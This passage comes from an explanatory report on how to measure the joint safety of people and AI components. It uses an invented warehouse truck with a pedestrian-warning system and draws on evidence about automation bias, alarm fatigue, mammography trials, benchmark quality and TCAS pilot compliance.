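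The more refined rates also leave out cases in which the person and the AI are both wrong from the start. Raees and Papangelis include these cases when they set out all eight combinations of a right or wrong first decision, right or wrong advice, and a right or wrong final decision. Someone who wants to know how often a truck will hit a worker whom both the driver and B overlooked needs those cases.

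Assessors should measure the action as well as the judgement behind it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which trainee doctors sometimes classified a breast image correctly although the AI's risk estimate was wrong. In 19.4% of those cases, they still chose the treatment plan that fitted the AI's estimate. For the truck, assessors should likewise record whether the driver braked, not whether the driver later says they noticed the worker.

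### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI product had made. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

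| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop probably overstates the harm in ordinary practice. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, a far higher share than with products in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. Correct suggestions may also have raised the scores in the middle column above what the radiologists would have scored without help.

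*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids that last difficulty because nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. False markings reduced the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%, while very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each group contributed only 30 ratings per condition, so the study is weak evidence that false markings don't affect experts, particularly as they did affect Dratsch's experts.

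A component that fails to warn can do as much damage as one that warns wrongly. Sánchez also reports an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers assessed 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity on the cancers that the AI missed was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it is directly relevant to the truck because drivers who come to treat silence as a sign that the path is clear will look less carefully in the encounters in which B has failed.

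Warning people about the problem may not solve it. In a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received deliberately flawed suggestions from a language model reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. In another experiment, physicians did about as badly whether the same wrong advice was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. This suggests that the difficulty lies in how people take advice when they are unsure, and that a warning in the truck's manual won't remove it.

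### False alarms, rare events and handovers

Alarm fatigue has the opposite effect. People who hear many false alarms respond to later ones more slowly or not at all. Products already in use can create these conditions. When researchers checked a model used in hundreds of American hospitals to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, about 88% of its alerts were false and it missed two thirds of the cases, according to Sánchez. A certifying body would also need to know how staff responded to the alerts, which those figures don't measure. The response may also differ between sites. At the quiet warehouse in the earlier example, only about one in seven of B's warnings was correct, so a response rate measured at the busy warehouse would probably be too high for the quiet one.

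Rarity also affects drivers and components differently. A frozen component has the same chance of detecting a given worker whether workers appear every minute or once a week, but people get worse at finding things they rarely see. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants searched images for a target.

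| Share of images with a target | Targets missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

The effect also occurs among professionals at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, so half the cases they saw showed cancer. The screening service missed a much higher percentage of the cancers than the six radiologists did.

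*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research in which drivers were also less likely to notice road hazards once hazards became rare, and describes the effect as stubborn. A trial that puts a person in front of the truck on every second approach could therefore make drivers look far more reliable than they will be in a warehouse where they meet someone once a day. The laboratory percentages don't apply to the warehouse, but such a trial would probably still overestimate the drivers' reliability.

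Loss of vigilance adds to this. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes vigilance experiments, in which people watch for brief signals over a long period, from screening, in which the image stays in front of the reader until the reader moves on. The truck driver's task is closer to the vigilance experiments. A worker may step out from behind a rack for two seconds, and a driver who looks away at that moment cannot go back and look again.

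A driver who has stopped paying attention also needs time to recover when the component hands over. Suppose the amber light for doubtful frames comes on when the truck is eight metres from a person, and the truck travels at 10 km/h and needs three metres to brake (invented values). The driver has five metres, or 1.8 seconds, to look up, find the person and press the pedal. A driver who was already watching the path may need one second and stop in time, but one who was reading a delivery list may need 2.5 seconds, and by then the truck is about a metre from the person and too close to stop. The manufacturer should therefore measure the time from the light to the brake after long uneventful stretches, and report the slowest responses as well as the average.

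Long use of an AI component may weaken a person's unaided skill. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland before and after their clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious growths in the bowel. When working without the AI, they found at least one such growth in 28.4% of procedures before its introduction and 22.4% after. The comparison covered only three months on each side and had no control group, so a change in the patients could explain the drop. If the effect is real, testing drivers in their first week with the truck will overestimate how well they later drive with its warning system off.

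### Why the two miss rates can't simply be multiplied

It is tempting to calculate the danger from two separate tests. If B misses 2% of people and an unaided driver misses 5% (invented figures), multiplying gives 0.1%, or 1 person in 1,000 whom both overlook. The correct formula is

P(both miss) = P(component misses) × P(driver misses, given that the component has missed)

As with two components that fail in the same dim light, the simple product is probably too low, because a dark jacket in a dim aisle is hard for a camera and for a person. With miss rates p and q and a correlation ρ between the two kinds of miss, the formula becomes

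P(both miss) = pq + ρ · √[ p(1 − p) · q(1 − q) ]

| Correlation between misses | Both miss | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.41% | 1 in 250 |
| 0.3 | 1.02% | 1 in 100 |
| 0.62, the highest possible here | 2.00% | 1 in 50 |

At the highest correlation, the driver overlooks everyone whom B overlooks and adds no protection at all. A correlation that sounds negligible already matters. Suppose 10% of encounters are hard, and that B misses 11% of people in them and 1% elsewhere, while the driver misses 32% and 2%. The overall miss rates are still 2% and 5%. But both miss the person in

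0.1 × 0.11 × 0.32 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.37%

of encounters, almost four times the simple product, although the correlation is only about 0.09.

Breast screening offers some evidence that the same cases are hard for people and components. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared how often two versions of a program gave their highest risk score to screen-detected cancers, which radiologists had found at the time, and to interval cancers, which came to light only after a screening that had found nothing.

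| Cancers given the highest score | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval | 45.0% | 44.5% |

Both versions did much better on the cancers that radiologists had also found, and the newer version improved only on those. It is the better detector by itself, but a radiologist working with it may gain little from the improvement.

Another part of the gap arises because some interval cancers were not yet visible at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists look again at the mammograms from 119 interval cancers. In 68.9% of them, a person could see no sign of cancer, so nobody had made an error. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a program correctly located 35%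 of 46 interval cancers, so a component can find things that people overlooked or could not have seen. The errors of people and components overlap only partly, and measuring the overlap requires testing both on the same cases.

For the truck, the driver's miss rate is therefore higher in the encounters that the component misses, because the scenes are harder than average and the silent buzzer may also have made the driver less watchful. The figure of 1 failure in 100 in the risk calculation has to come from those encounters, with drivers who are used to having the component switched on. A trial of unaided drivers in ordinary scenes would leave out both effects.

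### When a combination beats the better partner

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results on joint performance from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation, corrected for small samples.

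| Combination compared with | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = +0.46). When the AI alone was better, adding a person made the results worse (g = −0.54). Combinations also did worse than the better of the two on tasks with a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). They did better on tasks such as writing or drawing (g = +0.19), but only 34 results covered those tasks and the gain could be due to chance.

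One set of experiments illustrates the pattern with the same design and the same AI accuracy throughout.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results provide little evidence about other arrangements. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance.

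The pattern has persisted with newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find 420 papers on generative AI and analyse their 1,955 results. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone (+0.53) but fell short of the better partner (−0.35). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison, because most researchers had not tested the AI by itself. The agents may have misread some papers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis but were associated with larger gains over people alone in the 2026 one.

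In a trial that Sánchez reviews, fifty physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, 16 points above the median for physicians who had access to it.

The right comparison for the truck depends on the alternatives. If the only alternative is a truck without a warning, the driver and the component together just have to do better than the driver alone. If the manufacturer could let the component apply the brakes itself, the certifying body should also ask whether leaving the decision to the driver leads to more deaths.

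### Mammography screening

The Swedish MASAI trial tested radiologists and an AI component together in real breast screening. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI marked suspicious areas and sorted the examinations so that one radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest risk. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in The Lancet in 2026, gives the final results. The table also includes the detection rates that Sánchez reports from an earlier analysis.

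| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. Interval cancers matter because a programme could raise its detection rate by finding harmless tumours while still missing dangerous ones. The researchers had decided in advance to accept at most a 20% increase in interval cancers. The 95% confidence interval for the change ran from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, so the AI-supported programme met this limit, but the trial does not establish that AI support reduced interval cancers. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

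MASAI's success is consistent with the evidence on automation bias because the trial compared two complete ways of running a screening programme and measured outcomes for the women screened. Some radiologists may well have followed wrong suggestions, but the gains were larger than the losses. The task may also have helped. Sánchez points out that a radiologist can check a marked area at a glance, whereas checking a suggested diagnosis takes almost as much reasoning as making one. That explanation also fits the disappointing GPT-4 trial, though nobody has tested it directly.

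The result of a joint test depends on how the person and the software work together, as well as on the software itself. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result and the AI acted as an independent third reader. This prevents the AI's output from biasing the radiologists but saves them no reading time. A certificate based on one study's arrangement would not cover the other's, even with identical software. Likewise, replacing the truck's buzzer with a light or moving the alert out of the driver's view would require a new joint test.

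### EASA's four levels

The person's role determines how much of this an assessor has to measure. EASA divides AI in aviation into four levels according to the relationship between the system and its human user. It attaches no metric to the levels, so the last column of the table is an inference from the role at each level, applied to the truck.

| Level | Role of the AI | What the assessor would need to measure |
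|---|---|---|
| 0: non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Accuracy of the component |
| 1: augmentation and assistance | Supports a person's information gathering, analysis or decision | Whether the driver stops in time, and both reliance rates |
| 2: cooperation or collaboration | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | How often the driver notices and corrects a wrong action, and how quickly |
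| 3: advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Failures of the whole system without a driver to catch them |

The warning component is at level 1. If the manufacturer connected it to the brakes and asked the driver to supervise, the truck would move to level 2. The driver would then have less to do most of the time and a harder job in an emergency, so evidence from level 1 would not show that the new arrangement was safe.

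EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It asks for a clear and workable role, with training, responsibility, alerts, and a way to override the system and recover from its errors. It also suggests that authorities ask whether the expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions. Suppose a driver is expected to catch the one worker in 1,000 encounters whom the buzzer misses, after months in which it was nearly always right. The experiments on rare targets and silent prompts give good reason to doubt that this role is realistic until someone has measured how well drivers perform it.

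## Why benchmarks for safety-critical human-machine systems are hard to establish

A camera component reacts to a recorded scene much as it would to the same view in a warehouse, so candidates A, B and C can be tested on the same recordings. A driver can't be tested this way, and benchmarks that include people are rare. Of the 36 AI benchmarks, competitions and datasets that Cohn and Hernández-Orallo rated in their OECD chapter, only one measured AI systems working with people. Messina and colleagues applied the criteria from that chapter to the NIST and French campaigns.

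Two of their criteria conflict here. They prefer to isolate a test from outside influences, including human participants, but they also call for more benchmarks of AI that works with people. A benchmark that tests the truck and its driver together cannot be fully isolated.

### What a benchmark has to provide

The table lists five requirements for a benchmark of joint performance, with the main obstacle to each.

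| Requirement | For the truck and its driver | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Representative cases | Encounters and drivers like those in real warehouses | Dangerous encounters are rare, and drivers differ |
| A valid outcome | Whether the truck stops before it reaches someone | Nobody may put a person in real danger to find out |
| Repeatability | A second laboratory gets about the same result | The same driver may act differently next time |
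| Comparability | Every supplier's component faces the same test | Drivers adapt to the component they use |
| Resistance to being targeted | A better score means fewer collisions | Suppliers can tune a component to a known test |

Benchmarks that involve no people often fall short too. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 AI benchmarks against 46 criteria. For 14 of them, the developers had neither tested a model more than once nor reported any uncertainty, so users can't tell a real difference between two models from noise. Only three came with scripts that reproduce all the original results.

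MMLU, a widely used test of language models, scored lowest, at 5.5 out of 15, while GPQA, another language model test, scored 11.0. Companies reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality. The scoring is crude, since listing a contact person counts as much as reporting uncertainty. It also doesn't assess whether a benchmark measures what its designers intended.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of that last problem. A program that appeared to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays had learned to recognise the chest drains that doctors insert to treat them. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems published before 5 September 2021 but none published later, which suggests that it had memorised the older answers.

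The review covers about 110 studies, with examples from many fields. But the reviewers looked for papers that criticise benchmarks, so the review can't show how common the faults are. The reviewers also object that most benchmarks test a model once, without the people who will use it. Including users in the tests creates further problems.

### How many encounters a trial needs

Suppose a certifying body wants to show that the driver and the component together miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 people in the truck's path. The zero-failure bound requires about 3,000 critical encounters without a miss. If a realistic session contains one such encounter, the laboratory needs 3,000 sessions. Putting 20 encounters in each session reduces this to 150 sessions, but makes the drivers unrealistically alert.

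The truck's own target is much stricter. The risk calculation allows the component to miss 1 in 1,000 encounters and drivers to fail in 1% of those misses, so the joint miss rate must be below 1 in 100,000. Showing this directly takes about 300,000 encounters.

The laboratory could try to save time by testing drivers only in encounters where the component fails. About 300 such encounters without a collision would show that drivers fail less than once in 100. But if the component fails as rarely as it would in use, collecting 300 failures will take 300,000 encounters. If the laboratory plants failures more often, drivers will learn to distrust the buzzer. One compromise is to let 300 drivers work with a reliable component for several weeks and then plant one failure for each. This is expensive, and the laboratory can't reuse the drivers because they now know that the component can fail.

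Comparing two components also takes many encounters. If their joint miss rates are p₁ and p₂, the number needed for each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The trial needs about 2,300 encounters per component to distinguish a rate of 2% from 1%, and about 23,500 to distinguish 0.2% from 0.1%.

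These numbers hold only if the encounters are independent. If each driver contributes 20 encounters and a careless driver tends to be careless in all of them, the laboratory needs more encounters. If the correlation between a driver's encounters is 0.05 (an invented value), telling 2% from 1% takes nearly twice as many, about 4,500 encounters or 226 drivers per component.

Very large trials are possible in some fields. The Swedish mammography trial, for example, ran within an existing screening programme. Testers of a truck that isn't yet on sale, however, have to create the dangerous encounters themselves.

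### Why nobody can simply replay recorded encounters

Recordings could supply thousands of encounters cheaply, but they show how drivers behaved while using a different component. If component B warns a second earlier than the recorded one did, the driver would have braked earlier, and every later frame would show the person ahead at a different distance. The laboratory can use the recording to find out when B warns, but not what would have happened after the warning.

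Drivers also change their habits over months. In an invented example, a driver without a warning component takes a blind corner at 6 km/h, and someone steps out four metres ahead. If the driver reacts in one second and the truck brakes in about 1.1 metres, it stops after 2.8 metres. Once the driver relies on the component's buzzer, they may take the same corner at 10 km/h, and the truck then needs 5.8 metres to stop and hits the person. The buzzer doesn't help, because the camera can't see round the corner any earlier than the driver can.

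A benchmark built from the old recordings would count this corner as safe. It would also miss any benefit from drivers who become more careful. To compare A and B fairly, the laboratory therefore needs a separate group of drivers for each component who have had time to get used to it.

### Drivers, simulators, updates and confidential records

The choice of drivers can affect the result as much as the component does. A supplier allowed to train the test drivers could improve its score by giving them an extra day of practice, so the benchmark has to specify the drivers' training as well as their mix of experience. If it specifies these too narrowly, the result won't apply to a warehouse that hires temporary staff.

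A simulator lets the laboratory stage dangerous encounters safely, but drivers may take more risks because they know nobody can get hurt, or watch more carefully because they know they are being tested. Tests with a real truck and a foam dummy make the braking realistic, but drivers soon learn to expect dummies. No ethics committee should allow the most informative trial, which would send a real person into the path of a moving truck while the component gives no warning.

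Updates to a component can make a trial's result obsolete before the trial ends. At ten sessions per working day, a trial of 3,000 sessions takes 300 working days, which is more than a year. A supplier that retrains its component every three months would replace it at least four times in that time.

Warehouse operators could tell a laboratory which encounters between people and machines nearly end in a collision. But records of near misses can harm a company in court or with customers, so many operators will want to keep them confidential. Without these records, benchmark designers can't check whether the encounters in their benchmark resemble real ones.

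### How aviation measures collision avoidance

Aviation has dealt with many of these problems in testing the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which is mandatory worldwide on large passenger and cargo aircraft. The current generation, TCAS II, follows rules that engineers wrote. It tracks nearby aircraft and gives advice that the pilots have to carry out, just as the truck's driver has to act on the buzzer.

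According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *ACAS Safety Letter* (2022), a traffic advisory comes 20 to 48 seconds before the aircraft are closest and prepares the crew. A resolution advisory comes 15 to 35 seconds before that point and gives them a vertical manoeuvre, such as a climb or descent.

Researchers judge such systems by the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with the system) / P(near mid-air collision without it)

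*Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2018) defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A risk ratio below 1 means the collision avoidance system reduces the risk, and a ratio above 1 means the system increases it.

Two systems can have the same risk ratio but differ in how many new near collisions they cause. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 near collisions would occur without any system. With one system, 120 of them still occur, and its advice causes 30 new ones. With another, 60 still occur, and its advice causes 90 new ones. Both have a risk ratio of 0.15, but a certifying body may object more to the second because its advice endangers more aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely.

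The test cases come from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft approach each other. Londner and Moss used one based on US radar data to simulate nearly four million encounters. Radar records contain too few encounters that would have ended in a near collision, so the model generates many more of them and uses weights to correct for the excess, as in importance sampling.

A simulation also needs a model of how the pilot responds. In the standard model, the pilot starts to respond five seconds after the first advisory and changes the aircraft's vertical speed at 0.25 g. TCAS II uses the same assumptions to choose and time its advisories.

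Assessors can use the risk ratio to compare model families when every laboratory can reproduce the same encounters and pilots. ACAS X, a newer system, looks up its advice in tables. Its developers calculated in advance which advice has the lowest expected cost in each situation. Researchers have trained neural networks to approximate such tables in much less memory. An assessor can run the rules, the tables and the networks through the same encounters, because the ratio depends only on where the aircraft go. The comparison would show whether the networks' deviations from the tables make near collisions more likely.

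This comparison has two weaknesses. If developers optimise the tables with the assessor's encounter model, the test resembles one on training data, so the assessor also needs encounters from another source. The result also depends on the simulated pilot. In an invented example, two aircraft have a 50% chance of a near collision, which falls to 5% if the pilot follows advice to climb and to 10% if the pilot follows advice to descend. If the simulated pilot always obeys, a system that advises a climb looks better.

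In US radar data, however, pilots followed 58% of advisories to climb and 69% of advisories to descend, leaving out approaches to parallel runways. At these rates the chance of a near collision is

climb: 0.58 × 5% + 0.42 × 50% = 23.9%

descend: 0.69 × 10% + 0.31 × 50% = 22.4%

The system that advises a descent is now slightly better. Londner and Moss warn that simple pilot models can make comparisons between systems unfair in this way.

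### How often pilots respond as the model assumes

Londner and Moss examined 80,955 American encounters from 2008 to 2016 in which the first advisory was to climb or descend. Pilots responded in 56% of them. The study counted a response if the aircraft reached only 400 of the 1,500 feet per minute that the advisories call for, in the right direction and within 15 seconds. The share of pilots who responded as the standard model assumes must therefore have been lower.

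*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a study for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, applied a stricter definition to 12 months of European radar data. The table combines the study's results at eight seconds after each first advisory, with an allowance for the pilot's reaction time and the limit on acceleration.

| Advisory | Number | Followed | Followed weakly | Ignored or opposed | Exceeded |
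|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 30% | 41% | 26% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 34% | 35% | 27% | 4% |
| Level off | 759 | 63% | 28% | 4% | 5% |

Pilots followed 55% of these advisories correctly with the allowance, and 38% without it. A pilot in level flight who reacts exactly as the standard model assumes needs 8.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent, and so fails the stricter test at eight seconds. A benchmark's result can depend heavily on how its designers define a correct response, even when the radar data are good.

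Compliance also varied by type of operator, with airline pilots following 59% of advisories and business aircraft pilots 40%. Differences in training may contribute to such gaps. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, training covers the rarer and more demanding advisories only about 30% of the time, and about 5% of pilots who had not followed an advisory reported no TCAS training in the previous five years.

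Ignoring an advisory isn't always dangerous. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51% of American advisories came when the aircraft were already safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. On approaches to parallel runways, where pilots can often see the other aircraft, they followed only 45% of advisories to climb or descend. On these approaches, they followed 7% of advisories to reverse vertical direction.

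Suppose only one of the two aircraft has TCAS and its pilot responds in 66% of encounters, regardless of how dangerous they are. In the other 34% the original risk remains, so the risk ratio can't fall below 0.34, however good the advice is. If the ratio were 0.10 (an invented value) for a pilot who always followed the advice, it would be 0.66 × 0.10 + 0.34 ≈ 0.41 for this pilot.

Real pilots respond more often in some encounters than in others. Londner and Moss compared a constant response rate of 66% with rates that varied between encounters but had the same average. The varying rates made the risk ratio 11% higher when one aircraft had TCAS and 21% higher when both did. In the simulation, pilots tended to respond less often in the encounters where a response would have helped most. The truck's drivers may do the same if the encounters that B misses are also hard for people.

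The true effect may be smaller. Some of the low response rates came from flights in which the pilots probably had the other aircraft in sight, and Londner and Moss applied those rates to simulated head-on encounters in which only TCAS could prevent a near collision. Their model predicted the recorded responses better than a constant rate did (a Brier score of about 0.15 compared with 0.25), but they tested it on the same encounters they had used to build it.

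Another solution is to stop relying on the pilot's response. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air traffic research partnership, studied connecting TCAS to the autopilot on all equipped aircraft, as Airbus has done on some of its own. An autopilot's response is much easier to model than a person's. But pilots would then supervise the manoeuvre instead of flying it, and a benchmark would have to measure how well they do that.

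Even aviation has little direct evidence about the most dangerous cases. Michalski and Drozdowski's data cover more than nine million flight hours and a million encounters, but they found only 38 close encounters with a single advisory to climb or descend. Pilots had correctly followed the advisory in seven of them.

### Scenario libraries and simulated users

The truck industry could start with a scenario library, a shared collection of situations that every laboratory stages in the same way. One entry might specify a worker in dark clothing who steps out from behind a rack four metres ahead of a truck travelling at 8 km/h. The library would make component tests easier to compare and let trials with drivers start from the same situations. The certifying body could keep some entries secret and replace them regularly, so that suppliers can't tune their components to all of them. But a library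 fixes only the start of an encounter and can't reproduce the habits that drivers develop over months.

A simulated user is a program that stands in for the person, as the standard pilot does in the tests of TCAS. It allows millions of repeatable encounters, but suppliers can exploit its simplifications. If a simulated driver always brakes one second after the buzzer, false alarms don't affect the collision rate. B would then score better than A, even though A and its drivers did better in the earlier invented comparison, where B's drivers ignored some of B's warnings.

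A simulated driver should respond less often after many false alarms and in scenes that are hard to see. Its response rates have to come from real drivers, and they may not hold for a component that behaves differently from the ones those drivers used. Simulated users are most useful for rejecting poor designs early and for finding which assumptions affect the result most. A certificate should not rely on them until trials with people have confirmed their predictions for the component being certified.

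### Staged deployment and shared incident data

In a staged deployment, the manufacturer first releases a small number of trucks under tight limits and relaxes the limits as evidence accumulates. This solves the problems of realism and adaptation, because real drivers use the component in their normal work. At the invented rates used earlier, 50 trucks that each run 2,000 hours a year would have about 10,000 dangerous encounters annually, reaching 3,000 in less than four months.

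But if the joint miss rate were 1 in 1,000, those 3,000 encounters would include about three collisions. A staged deployment therefore can't replace a test before release. It is easier to justify if earlier tests suggest a much lower rate and the trucks start at a speed where a collision is unlikely to cause serious injury. The manufacturer then needs new evidence before it raises the speed, because at higher speeds drivers have less time to react and the truck takes longer to stop. Even 500 trucks would need three years to accumulate the 300,000 encounters required for the target of 1 in 100,000.

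Shared incident data could shorten this for later products. In aviation, an aircraft's transponder transmits a message to ground radar whenever TCAS issues a resolution advisory, so researchers can study responses without waiting for airlines or pilots to report them. The American monitoring network used by Londner and Moss had recorded more than 700,000 encounters with advisories since 2008. Its radars are mostly near large airports, so even this dataset over-represents some kinds of flight.

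Truck manufacturers could record comparable data automatically, including each warning, the truck's speed and the time until the driver braked. An independent body could remove the names of companies and drivers before it released the data. The body would also need the hours driven and, as when monitoring a single manufacturer's trucks, a random sample of ordinary footage.
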